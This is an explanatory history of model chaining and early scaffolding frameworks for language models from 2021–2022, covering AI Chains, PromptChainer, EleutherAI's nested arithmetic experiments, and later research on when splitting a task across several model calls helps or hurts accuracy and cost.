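# Model chaining and the first scaffolding frameworks for language models, 2021–2022

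## What a language model could do in one call in 2021

Model chaining links several calls to a language model by putting text from one call into the input of a later one. It is one kind of scaffolding, the program code around a language model that prepares its inputs, uses its outputs and determines when to call it again. Between October 2021 and November 2022, scaffolding went from a research idea to a library that programmers could install. Its builders were mostly trying to get around the limits of a single call to a model such as GPT-3, and their designs are hard to understand without knowing those limits.

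### Text in, text out

A language model is a function from text to text. It works on tokens, which are chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the passage is long enough. In *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, Pike gives the example "The quick brown fox jumped over the", where the likely next token is "lazy". The whole loop counts as one call because the caller sends text once and gets text back once.

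*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, as a network with 175 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 to outside developers through a "text in, text out" interface. A developer's program sent a prompt, the text to be continued, and received the continuation, called a completion.

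A call included a few settings along with the prompt. The sample call in Changelog's *OpenAI now has an API* specifies a model, a maximum completion length of 100 tokens, a stop at the first line break and a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) used 0.7 for brainstorming and 0.0 for sorting inputs into categories, where variety is not useful.

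The prompt also told the model which task to do. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task ("Translate this sentence into French"). A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples and leaves the last one unfinished. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a tiny one for judging film comments:

```
Input: Subpar acting.    Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.   Sentiment: Positive
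Input: Amazing.          Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where the answer belongs, so a plausible continuation is also an answer, in this case "Positive". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, about as many as fit in the model's context window. Developers soon saved the fixed parts of such prompts as prompt templates, with blanks that a program filled in before each call.

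### A completion and nothing else

The GPT-3 of 2021 was a completion model. It continued text, and a continuation is often not a reply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows what happened with this prompt:

> Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.

GPT-3's completion began:

> Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old.

The model then produced more requests of the same sort, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. They are useless as an answer but reasonable as a continuation, because a page that contains one such line may well be a list of exercises.

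There was no chat interface either, and the model kept no memory of earlier calls. According to Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain* (2023), anyone who wanted a chatbot had to join all the earlier messages together, send them in the prompt and ask for a completion. A call also didn't search the web or run code. If the completion contained Python, it was returned as text and ran only if the developer's own program executed it.

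All of this had to fit into the context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can process in one call. The original GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. *GPT Tree Index*, by the programmer Jerry Liu, gives 4,096 for the Davinci model of late 2022. OpenAI's documentation for text-davinci-003 listed 4,000, according to a user in the forum thread *Does the text-davinci-003 model support 4000 or 4096 tokens?*, but the difference hardly mattered to developers. The prompt and the completion shared the window, so as a document, or a conversation sent again at every turn, grew longer, it left less room for the answer and eventually none.

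### Where one call fell short

Within these limits, a single call could translate, summarise, answer trivia questions or write a passable short news article. It did worse when a request had several goals. Wu and colleagues give the example of blunt feedback on a talk by an imaginary presenter, Alex, who puts too much text on the slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage the audience. Their prompt asked for a friendlier version with concrete suggestions for each problem. The model could adjust tone and could produce suggestions, but in one call it returned a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete advice on every problem. This is only one example, and the researchers who chose it had a remedy to propose, but the difficulty was common.

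Problems that take several steps were harder still. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 arithmetic questions in plain words, with solved examples in the prompt. It got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Accuracy was just 21.3% on problems such as 9*(7+5), which use one-digit numbers but require two operations.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps, written in words, that leads to a final answer. The model writes the whole series in one completion, whereas model chaining uses several calls.

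Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out reasoning steps by including such steps in the solved examples. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, eight of these examples raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, from 15.6% to 46.9%. Examples with a row of dots in place of the reasoning did about as well as ordinary prompting, and so did examples with the reasoning placed after the answer. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain the gain; the model has to write the steps in words before the answer. This fits how models generate text one token at a time, using everything already written as input for the next token.

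Chain-of-thought prompting did not help every model. In the same experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model's score fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and small models generally wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Text-davinci-002 still got more than half of the problems wrong. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, they judged 46% of the chains almost correct, with only a calculation error, a symbol mix-up or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

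A language model generates each token based on the tokens before it. This is why a chain of thought works, but it also means that an early mistake in a long output becomes part of the input for everything after it. Wu and colleagues connect this to repetitive text and to models' difficulty producing varied ideas in one call. Brown and colleagues report that long samples from their own model, GPT-3, sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted earlier text.

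Results also depended on how the prompt was written. Zhao and colleagues took four solved examples for judging the sentiment of film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy went from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They used a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 rather than the full model, but found that the variation could stay high in larger versions too. Part of the cause was a bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. When "N/A" replaced "Amazing." in the prompt above, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would have given 50%. Correcting for this bias raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks, but it required access to the model's probabilities and some care with each prompt.

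Chain-of-thought prompts gave steadier results on arithmetic than on other tasks. On a task that involved tracking a flipped coin, Wei and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy with one co-author's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. A developer could not tell in advance how well a given prompt would work.

Finally, a model could not supply facts missing from its training text. Most of GPT-3's training mix was web pages from 2016 to 2019, which presumably did not include companies' internal files. Even on older public facts, its results were mixed. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt scored 29.9%, against 44.5% for a fine-tuned system that looked up passages before answering. On another set, TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the look-up system 68.0%, so looking up passages did not always give better results, at least for well-known trivia.

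The gaps were also hard to notice because a completion model fills them with fluent text. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022) shows the older InstructGPT responding to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015 by describing how excited he was to be there.

### Scaffolding and fine-tuning

Developers had two broad ways to deal with these failures, fine-tuning and scaffolding. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged and changes the process around the model.

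The moon-landing prompt could be fixed either way. OpenAI trained the model further with human feedback, and the resulting InstructGPT models responded by starting to explain that people went to the moon. Someone with access only to the original GPT-3 could instead write a template containing two or three questions, each followed by a good answer, and have a program add the new question at the end, making an answer the likely continuation. Brown and colleagues call this "in-context learning", a slightly misleading name because nothing in the model changes and the next call starts afresh.

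A small experiment by Wei and colleagues used scaffolding in almost its simplest form. Some chains of thought were correct except for the arithmetic, so they had a Python program recalculate each equation in the completion and carry the result into later equations. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 46.9% to 49.6%. LaMDA gained more on MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, going from 57.9% to 69.3%. The calculator was a tool in the sense that later builders used the word, meaning software that a model can have run for it.

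The best earlier GSM8K result, 55%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model trained to check its solutions. Prompting plus a calculator came fairly close without any task-specific training, although the comparison is loose because the underlying models differed. The result also depended heavily on the model. Code around a model can correct arithmetic and supply missing text, but it needs usable output from the model. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, reached 6.9% on the same problems with both chain-of-thought prompting and a calculator.

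Scaffolding and fine-tuning are compatible, and much of the scaffolding of 2022 used models that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Scaffolding let more people try to improve a system, because it required only the ability to send prompts and write ordinary code.

### From AI Chains to ChatGPT

The main works appeared within fourteen months:

- October 2021: *AI Chains*, in which Wu and colleagues split a task across several prompts to the same model. The conference version followed in spring 2022.
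- March 2022: PromptChainer, a visual editor for building chains.
- July 2022: *Language Model Cascades*, a paper that treats combinations of model calls as probabilistic programs.
- September 2022: ACT-1, a model that the company Adept trained to operate software; natbot, Nat Friedman's program for steering a web browser with GPT-3; and ICE, a Python library from the research organisation Ought for writing and inspecting programs made of model calls. The forum post *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022) introduced ICE on 28 September, and Ought (2022) announced it on its own site on 6 October.
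- October 2022: LangChain, Harrison Chase's library of common parts for such programs, which he built and launched between 16 and 25 October by Latent Space's account.
- November 2022: GPT Index, Liu's tool for putting questions to texts longer than the context window; and ChatGPT, which gave the public a model trained for conversation.

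## Chains that split one task across several model calls

*AI Chains* came from Google Research, where its first author, Tongshuang Wu, was an intern from the University of Washington. Wu and colleagues proposed chaining, which they define as dividing a complex task into smaller steps, running the model independently on each, and passing the results to later steps.

Wu and colleagues wanted to address three familiar weaknesses of language models: poor multi-step reasoning, sensitivity to the prompt, and the build-up of a model's own mistakes in long outputs, which they called exposure bias. They thought these weaknesses mostly came from tasks that were too broad. A model that fails at a broad task may still do a narrow one well, and some narrow tasks, such as splitting a problem into parts or cleaning up messy input, make the next call's task easier. They tested this hypothesis mainly through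 a user study.

### Eight operations from 73 demos

To find out which narrow tasks a model could handle, Wu and colleagues collected 73 demonstrations from model providers' websites, social media and published case studies. They dropped open-ended ones, such as general chatbots, and sorted the rest into eight "primitive operations", each small enough for a single call.

| Group | Operation | What one call does | Demos |
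|---|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Classification | Assigns the input to a category | 6 |
| Gather new text | Factual query | Supplies a fact | 11 |
| | Generation | Invents something, such as a very short story | 8 |
| | Ideation | Lists ideas or examples | 8 |
| Reorganise text | Information extraction | Picks out particular details | 9 |
| | Rewriting | Turns one text into another form | 26 |
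| | Split points | Turns one text into a list | 1 |
| | Compose points | Merges a list into one text | 4 |

The groups correspond roughly to the weaknesses. Classification can stop a bad request before any reasoning starts. One example prompt checks whether "What is the square root of banana" is answerable. The gathering operations build up long or varied material in small pieces, which limits the effect of exposure bias. Most of the reorganising operations put text into a form the model handles better, while Split points makes a problem smaller.

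More than a third of the demos were rewriting tasks, and only one was a splitting task, which turned a description of a route into turn-by-turn directions. Yet the paper's main example depends on splitting and composing. People had also chosen these demos to show off, so they are evidence of what a single call could do at its best, but little evidence of how reliably it could do it. Wu and colleagues present the list as a starting point that may be incomplete.

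Each operation has a prompt template, a default temperature and a rule for reading the output. A chain needs this rule because a model returns one string of text. If the next step needs three separate items, ordinary code has to find the numbered lines in that string and separate them.

### The peer-review example

The blunt feedback on Alex's presentation, which a single call turned into a vague paragraph, shows how the operations fit together. The chain begins with Split points:

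```
Split the feedback paragraph into a list of Alex's presentation problems.
Feedback: [the original paragraph]
Alex's problems:
```

The model completes this with a numbered list: "Too much text", "No clear structure" and "Does not engage with audience". The program cuts the list into three strings and puts each one into its own Ideation prompt. A template can include a solved example, as here:

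```
Given Alex's presentation problem, the following is a list of suggestions.
Problem: mumbles when presenting
Suggestion: enunciate each syllable
Problem: too much text
Suggestion:
```

For the crowded slides, a likely completion is "use more graphics on the slides". Two more calls generate suggestions for the missing structure and the neglected audience. Each prompt mentions only one problem, so ideas about the slides can't displace ideas about the audience.

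Compose points then puts everything together:

```
Write one friendly paragraph to cover all the problems and suggestions for improvement.
Problems: [the three problems]
Suggestions: [the suggestions for each problem]
Review:
```

The completion opens with "Your presentation was interesting!" and then covers the problems and the advice. The three steps use five calls in total.

Users can intervene between calls. The interface that Wu and colleagues built shows the chain as a flow chart and lets users edit any step's prompt, the text passed between steps, or the chain's structure. In one screenshot, a user has replaced the suggestion "read outlines" with "emphasize main points" before the model writes the final paragraph. With a single prompt, the user would have to wait for the finished paragraph and then correct it.

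The last call doesn't receive the original feedback, so anything the first call leaves out is lost. Treating the problems one by one can also lead to worse advice. Wu and colleagues give the example of a speaker who is both unengaging and too quiet, for whom advice that considered both problems together would be better.

A chain can also branch. In a second design, for people who type slowly with their eyes, a Classification step checks whether the typed text contains an abbreviation. If it does, a Rewriting step expands "LTSG" into options such as "Let's go" and "Let's get"; if it doesn't, a Generation step continues the sentence. The model's answer determines which branch runs, but the designer wrote both beforehand. *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a later chain-building tool, notes that the earlier tool had no loops or variables and could not combine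 different models.

### What came from crowdsourcing

The idea of splitting work into pieces for unreliable workers was about a decade old, and Wu and colleagues credit it to crowdsourcing. In crowdsourcing, a requester divides a job into small paid tasks for strangers on the internet, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

One of their models was *Soylent* (2010), by Bernstein, Little and colleagues, a word-processor add-in that sent passages to such workers for shortening or proofreading. Bernstein and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single misspelling in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much and introduced new mistakes. To address this, Soylent used a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a text, about ten workers first mark passages that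 could be cut, and the software keeps those that at least a fifth of them agree on. Three to five others then rewrite each passage, and three to five new people vote on the rewrites. Finding is separate from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will always pick the easiest error. In a proofreading trial, the procedure caught 33 of 49 errors, while Microsoft Word's grammar checker caught 15.

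The other model was Partition-Map-Reduce. Boris Smus, who programmed the CrowdForge system around it, describes a partition task as one-to-many, a map task as one-to-one and a reduce task as many-to-one. The same mappings appear in *AI Chains*, where Split points is a partition and Compose points is a reduction. A human worker can make sense of a loosely described task, but a model in 2021 often couldn't, so Wu and colleagues specify the middle step as Ideation, with its own template.

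The analogy between chaining and crowdsourcing has limits. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, surveyed 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing and 39 on chains, and rebuilt three crowdsourcing procedures with language models. Models write long texts much faster than people do, so some divisions of labour that made sense for a crowd become unnecessary. However, ten completions from one model may be much more alike than the answers of ten strangers, so a chain's designer has to create variety deliberately. Models also have trouble checking their own work, which is a problem for any procedure that ends with a vote.

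In an introduction to a reprint of the *Soylent* paper, Kittur (2015) notes that quality could suffer when an edit in one place called for changes in another. This weakness carried over, and Alex's related problems are an example.

### The user study

Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company, among them designers, linguists and data analysts. Half had never written a prompt. After a half-hour tutorial, each participant did one task twice, once with the chaining interface and once with Sandbox, a plain text box modelled on OpenAI's page for trying out GPT-3. Half of the participants rewrote the feedback for Alex. The other half had to make at least ten varied English–French flashcards suited to someone travelling to Paris. Wu and colleagues balanced the order of the interfaces across participants and allowed up to 25 minutes for each attempt. Both interfaces ran the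 same version of LaMDA, which had no dialogue training.

Two people who had not taken part then compared each participant's two results without knowing which was which. One preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%), and the other in 16 (80%).

| Measure | Chaining | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| "Helped me think through the task" (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Control (1–7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.6 |
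| Satisfaction with own result (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Reruns with nothing changed | 36% | 51% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 77% | 41% |
| Edits that threw the model's text away | 18% | 45% |
| Edits that added new text by hand | 5% | 14% |
| Average time in minutes | 14.6 | 12.4 |

Participants also rated the chaining interface 5.4 out of 7 for transparency, statistically significantly higher than Sandbox (p = 0.002). But they knew which interface they were rating, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the blind comparisons.

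The logs of participants' actions are more informative. In Sandbox, about half of the reruns used an unchanged prompt to get a new completion. When participants did edit, they often deleted the output and started again. With the chain, they mostly kept the model's text and improved it. Some explained that a change to one step could not spoil the others. Four of the flashcard makers even set a different temperature for each step, high for brainstorming and low for translation, which none of them did in Sandbox.

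The difference in time was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the chain takes no longer. Times varied a good deal from person to person, and with 20 participants the study could easily have missed a real slowdown of a couple of minutes.

Nine of the 20 participants said that chains were more complex and harder to learn, four had trouble seeing how a local edit would affect the final result, and three preferred Sandbox for trying things out. But Sandbox's freedom also had a drawback, as five participants strayed from the task while using it. One of them saw the model produce "That man is suspicious to me" as a sentence for a flashcard and started trying to get the model to tell a story.

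### Was it the chaining?

The researchers wrote the chains before the participants began, using their understanding of the task to work out that a good review needs a list of problems, then suggestions, then a paragraph. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having a good plan, regardless of the number of calls.

Wu and colleagues tried to even this out by giving Sandbox users default prompts that they knew worked reasonably well. For the review, users could request the whole rewrite at once, or first request suggestions and then a paragraph combining them with the problems. Nine of the ten people on this task worked in two steps, although three of them had the model write only the suggestions and merged the text themselves. The control condition for the review therefore included much of the plan, but not the separate list of problems or the separate call for each problem.

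The flashcard comparison is less fair. All three default prompts went straight to English–French sentence pairs. The chain first brainstormed situations a visitor to Paris might face, then wrote English sentences for each and translated them. Since the task called for varied flashcards, that first step was an advantage, and Sandbox users had to think of it themselves. Four of the ten used the model only as a translator. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Sandbox left the model's "latent capabilities" unused, but it could equally mean that nobody had suggested brainstorming with the model. The raters' preferences cover both tasks together, so they do not show how much each task contributed.

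Some evidence, however, suggests that the chain supplied more than knowledge of the right steps. Participants who used the chain before Sandbox already knew the plan but still struggled to reproduce it. One combined sentence writing and translation in a single instruction, which the model failed to follow. Another split Alex's problems by hand but kept adding the results to one prompt and became "very nervous to edit anything". These are individual cases, and the second person could have started a fresh prompt for each problem.

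A small trial with faulty charts comes closer to isolating the effect of the model calls, because it did not depend on participants' editing. The chain translated each chart's code into plain language, checked it against design rules and then rewrote the code. In five test cases, it named the broken rule every time and offered a useful fix twice. Single calls, tried with several prompt designs, reasoned correctly in at most one case. But the trial used very few charts, and one of the paper's authors judged the answers.

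The results are decent evidence that people did better work with a ready-made chain of editable steps than with a text box. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of splitting the calls by itself. People showed they could adapt a chain, as 15 of the 20 proposed a change to the default one and 11 got a change of their own to run. Whether they could build one from scratch was left to later work, including PromptChainer.

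### One long prompt, a chain of thought and a chain

The missing comparison is between a chain and what researchers later called a stepwise prompt, a single prompt that contains the same plan. A stepwise prompt instructs the model to list the problems, then suggest improvements, then write the paragraph, all in one completion.

The output of a single call may look just like a chain's. A chain of thought also takes only one call, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left papers on it out of their survey. They also left out systems that only ask several workers the same question at once and count votes, because no worker's output feeds into another's task. Any step of a chain may still contain a chain of thought.

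The important difference between a chain and a single completion is the text the model sees at each step. In a single completion, the model sees the instructions for later steps while writing the first, and by the last step it sees everything before it, including false starts. In a chain, the program chooses what each call receives. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the usual reason for separate prompts, which is that each can be shorter, contain only what is relevant, and be easier to respond to.

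Showing a model the later steps of a task can make its early work worse. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024), by Sun, Yuan and colleagues, had a model draft, criticise and refine summaries, either in a chain of separate calls or under a single stepwise prompt. The chain won 77 of 100 comparisons. First drafts were often worse under the stepwise prompt, and the researchers suspect that the model wrote weaker drafts because it knew a correction would follow.

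### What splitting does for newer models

Separate calls still help with some tasks, even though models have improved greatly since LaMDA and many now reason at length before they answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, giving one point for a correct answer, minus eight for a wrong one and zero for declining. To do well, a model has to find an answer, estimate its confidence and judge whether the expected score justifies answering. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, six models averaged −3.43 when one stepwise prompt covered all three skills and −1.31 when each skill had its own call, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is correct. Two reasoning models also improved, o3-mini from −1.94 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.68 to −0.23.

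Those are large gains, but declining every question would have scored zero, so even with the chain the models answered too often. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, the chain slightly lowered the average score, because models declined questions on which guessing would have raised their expected score.

In that experiment, the confidence step received only the letter of the chosen answer. When the researchers also passed along the model's reasoning, the model's confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answer was right, and the final score was worse in 10 of 12 comparisons.

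Splitting a task can also sharply reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran mathematics problems through chains on 21 models with publicly downloadable weights. Each step after the first received either only the previous step's output or that output plus the original problem. The worst case was gemma-3-12B with a four-step chain on the MATH-500 problem set, which solved 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it. A single call with a chain of thought solved 79.5%. In a control run on a second problem set, accuracy did not recover when most of the original problem's words were replaced with blanks, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from a longer prompt.

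The wording of a single step made a large difference. A step that listed the quantities in a problem tended to leave out how they were related. In a three-step chain, telling the model to keep "every relationship stated between them" in that step cut the loss on gemma-3-12B from 36.5 points to 7.0. The Alex example has the same gap, because its last call never receives the feedback. Here the gap was measured on problems with a right answer, and a missing detail does much more harm in algebra than in friendly advice.

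Repeating the original question at each step does not always make a chain perform as well as a single model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. One of its designs gave every step the original question, the full plan and all earlier outputs. A single model still did better than the split systems when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. Without equal budgets, a chain could do better simply because it generated more reasoning text.

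Weaker models seem to gain more from splitting a task. *EffGen* (2026) reports that chains of three or four steps raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on research, analysis and coding tasks from 62.5% to 86%. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one model doing office-software tasks alone with a planner and an executor working as a pair. The pair's advantage shrank as models got stronger, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the two setups were almost equally accurate. The paper attributes this to the stronger model doing the planning itself.

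Model size does not fully explain whether splitting a task helps, though. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, also a small model, on questions about long documents and found that a multi-step workflow scored 40.5%, against 48.0% for a single model. The workflow did much better than the single model only on a harder version of the data, which the researchers had created to require several steps.

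Splitting a task can make a model fail at work it can complete from a single prompt. In the data-analysis tests in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when it received all the instructions together and wrote one script. When the work was divided into steps, each with its own script, it completed no runs because the second script always used the wrong file path.

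Some of a plan's value may not depend on separate calls with separate contexts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) took workflows designed for several model agents and had one model play all the roles in a continuous conversation. The single model did as well or slightly better. It also cost less, partly because it could reuse its computation on earlier text.

Cost is now easier to calculate than it was in 2021. Wu and colleagues argued that the extra calls were worth paying for because they saved the expense of training a special model. With a capable general model on hand, the alternative is one good call. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, give a condition for when a chain is the cheaper option, counting only the tokens that models write:

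```
α × [(1 − f) + f × r] < 1
```

Here α is the chain's output length divided by that of the single call, f is the share of the chain's output that comes from a cheaper model, and r is the cheaper model's price as a fraction of the stronger one's. If one model does everything, as in *AI Chains*, f is zero and the chain saves money only when its output is shorter than the single call's. If the chain's output is three times as long and the cheaper model costs a fortieth as much as the stronger one, the cheaper model must write about 68% of the text for the chain to break even.

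Zettl and Gosmar tested chaining on 135 programming tasks. A chain of planner, coder and reviewer, all using Claude Opus 5.5, cost 3.22 times as much as a single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. Using the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 for planning and reviewing cut the chain's cost by 61%, but it still cost more than the single call and solved fewer tasks. Choosing one of the two models for each whole task offered a better saving. With perfect hindsight about which to choose, a single call per task would have succeeded in 94.3% of runs, at half the stronger model's cost per solved task.

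## How chains fail and how builders checked the steps

Each step in a chain is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose a chain has five steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently of one another, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

Checking each step can make a chain much more reliable. If the checks repair half of the errors, each step's failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, and a five-step chain succeeds 77% of the time (0.95^5). A ten-step chain succeeds 35% of the time without checks and 60% with them.

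### When errors are not independent

The steps of a chain rarely fail independently, so the simple product of their success rates can be too low or too high. It is too low when the same inputs cause trouble at every step. If every step succeeds on all of the easy half of the inputs and 80% of the hard half, each step still succeeds on 90% of inputs overall, but the chain now succeeds on 66%. If all the failures fell on the same tenth of the inputs, the chain would succeed on 90%.

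Multiplying the steps' success rates overestimates a chain's reliability when a builder measures each step on clean test inputs but then feeds it messier output from another model call. If the first step of a five-step chain succeeds 90% of the time and the other four succeed only 80% of the time on such output, the whole chain succeeds about 37% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the result, which is truer of arithmetic than of the friendly feedback for Alex.

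Different checks can also miss the same errors. A second check that caught half of the remaining errors would raise the five-step chain from 77% to 88%, but one that missed exactly what the first missed would add nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of wrongly accepting an error as varying from one error to the next. Some errors are both typical of the model that wrote the answer and very hard for the checker to detect, so repeated checks remove the easy errors and leave these. The paper therefore recommends measuring a checker on the generating model's own mistakes, since a checker that does well on artificial ones may still miss them.

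### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open research group, measured how accuracy falls as steps accumulate. Its experiment was an early test of factored cognition, the idea of breaking a thinking task into many small and mostly independent pieces. GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions with brackets inside brackets, working from the inside out:

```
(3 + (8 - 6) * 4) * 2 = (3 + 2 * 4) * 2 = (3 + 8) * 2 = 11 * 2 = 22
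```

Each problem came after ten solved examples, which showed every intermediate step in one version and only the answer in the other. "Depth" in the table is the amount of nesting, and "predicted" is the accuracy GPT-3 would have had if each extra level were independent and as hard as the first.

| Depth | Answer only | With steps | Predicted with steps | Malformed output with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
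| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | – | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 29.2% | 46.3% |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 at least four times as accurate at every depth. Padding the answer-only version with blank tokens to the same length slightly lowered its accuracy, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

But accuracy fell faster than simple multiplication predicts. One reason is that GPT-3 increasingly failed to follow the format. By depth 3, nearly half of its outputs had the wrong number of steps or a step that a program could not read, usually because of unbalanced brackets. EleutherAI suspects that the individual steps also became too complex for the model. It reports that incorrect steps rose from 34% to 80%, but these figures are so close to the share of wrong final answers that they probably reveal little about individual steps.

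GPT-3 wrote all these steps in one completion, so this part of the experiment tested a chain of thought. A second task used separate calls. It defined a function using two values of a simpler function, which could itself depend on two values of a still simpler one. One type of call listed the values GPT-3 needed, and another combined them. The work roughly doubles with each level, and accuracy fell from 22.0% to 5.7% to 0.9% as levels were added. Direct answers scored 2.8%, 0.6% and zero, so splitting the task helped, but accuracy at the deepest level was still too low to be useful.

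Errors in the prompts may have made things worse. A sample that EleutherAI published gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the sum. If the other examples had the same error, they gave GPT-3 a confusing pattern to follow.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't help much if the model can't do one of them. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options, including worked solutions in the prompt made almost no difference. Scores stayed between 20.8% and 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI attributes this to the solutions skipping the hard part, such as realising that a problem calls for multiplying speed by time.

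### PromptChainer and the broken handover

It is hard to tell from a chain's final answer alone which step went wrong. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a visual editor meant to help with this. The project studied what people need when they write their own chains, since the *AI Chains* participants had started from ready-made ones. Over three months, two software engineers and three designers built chains, at first without any special tool, and reported the problems they had.

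In PromptChainer, each step is a box on the screen, called a node, and lines between the boxes carry text from one to the next. There are eight types:

| Group | Node type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generic LLM | Sends a prompt to the model and passes on the completion |
| | LLM Classifier | Uses the completion to filter inputs or choose a branch |
| Helper | Evaluation | Filters or ranks completions, for example by politeness |
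| | Processing | Applies a ready-made conversion, such as splitting a numbered list |
| | Generic JavaScript | Runs code that the user writes |
| Communication | Data Input | Supplies the chain's starting text |
| | User Action | Lets a person edit text partway through |
| | API Call | Calls an outside service |

A chatbot about music uses most of them. A classifier first checks whether the user's message is about music. For a question about country singers, a model node produces "1) Garth Brooks 2) George Strait", and a helper splits this list at the numbers. Other nodes format a search query, call YouTube and screen text for toxic language.

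The splitter works only if the model numbers its list. In ordinary programming, a function has a signature that states what kind of data it takes and returns, so other code can rely on it. A prompt has no such guarantee. Rewording a prompt to get better suggestions may make the model return a numbered list instead of short phrases. The edited step looks fine, but the next one breaks. Wu and colleagues describe this as an unstable function signature.

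PromptChainer solves part of the problem by taking the names of a node's inputs from the blanks in the prompt template. Renaming a blank also renames the input, so no out-of-date connections remain. PromptChainer can't force the model to keep its output in one format, so it relies on a gallery of example prompts whose usual output the helper nodes can read.

A bad output can also look normal, and the next step then builds on it. Wu and colleagues call these cascading errors and borrowed three debugging methods from software engineering to deal with them. A unit test runs one step alone on sample inputs. An end-to-end run executes the whole chain and logs each step's output. A breakpoint pauses the chain so the user can correct an output before the next step uses it. If the corrected text leads to a good result, the later steps are probably sound and the fault lies earlier.

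### Four people and a story about Morris

Three designers and one developer at Google then tried the editor. The researchers had approached them personally. Each brought a task that seemed to need several model calls, along with draft prompts, and had an hour to turn these into a chain. All four succeeded, and their chains averaged 5.5 nodes. Two of the chains branched according to a classifier, and two built up text in stages.

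One participant used chaining to make a step easy to replace, rather than to get around the model's limits. They knew that a single prompt could suggest summer activities, but chose a general idea generator followed by a classifier for summer activities, which they could swap for another classifier.

One participant's story-writing chain had a fault that appeared only when two of its steps ran together. The first step drafted an outline, and a later step wrote a paragraph for each point. The participant wanted the story to finish with "The End", so the outline step added those words as its last point. The paragraph step then repeated them, producing "The End The End The End." Each step had roughly followed its prompt, and a unit test of the outline step would have found nothing wrong. With some help from the person running the session, the participant removed the words from the outline and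 added a little code to put them at the end of the story.

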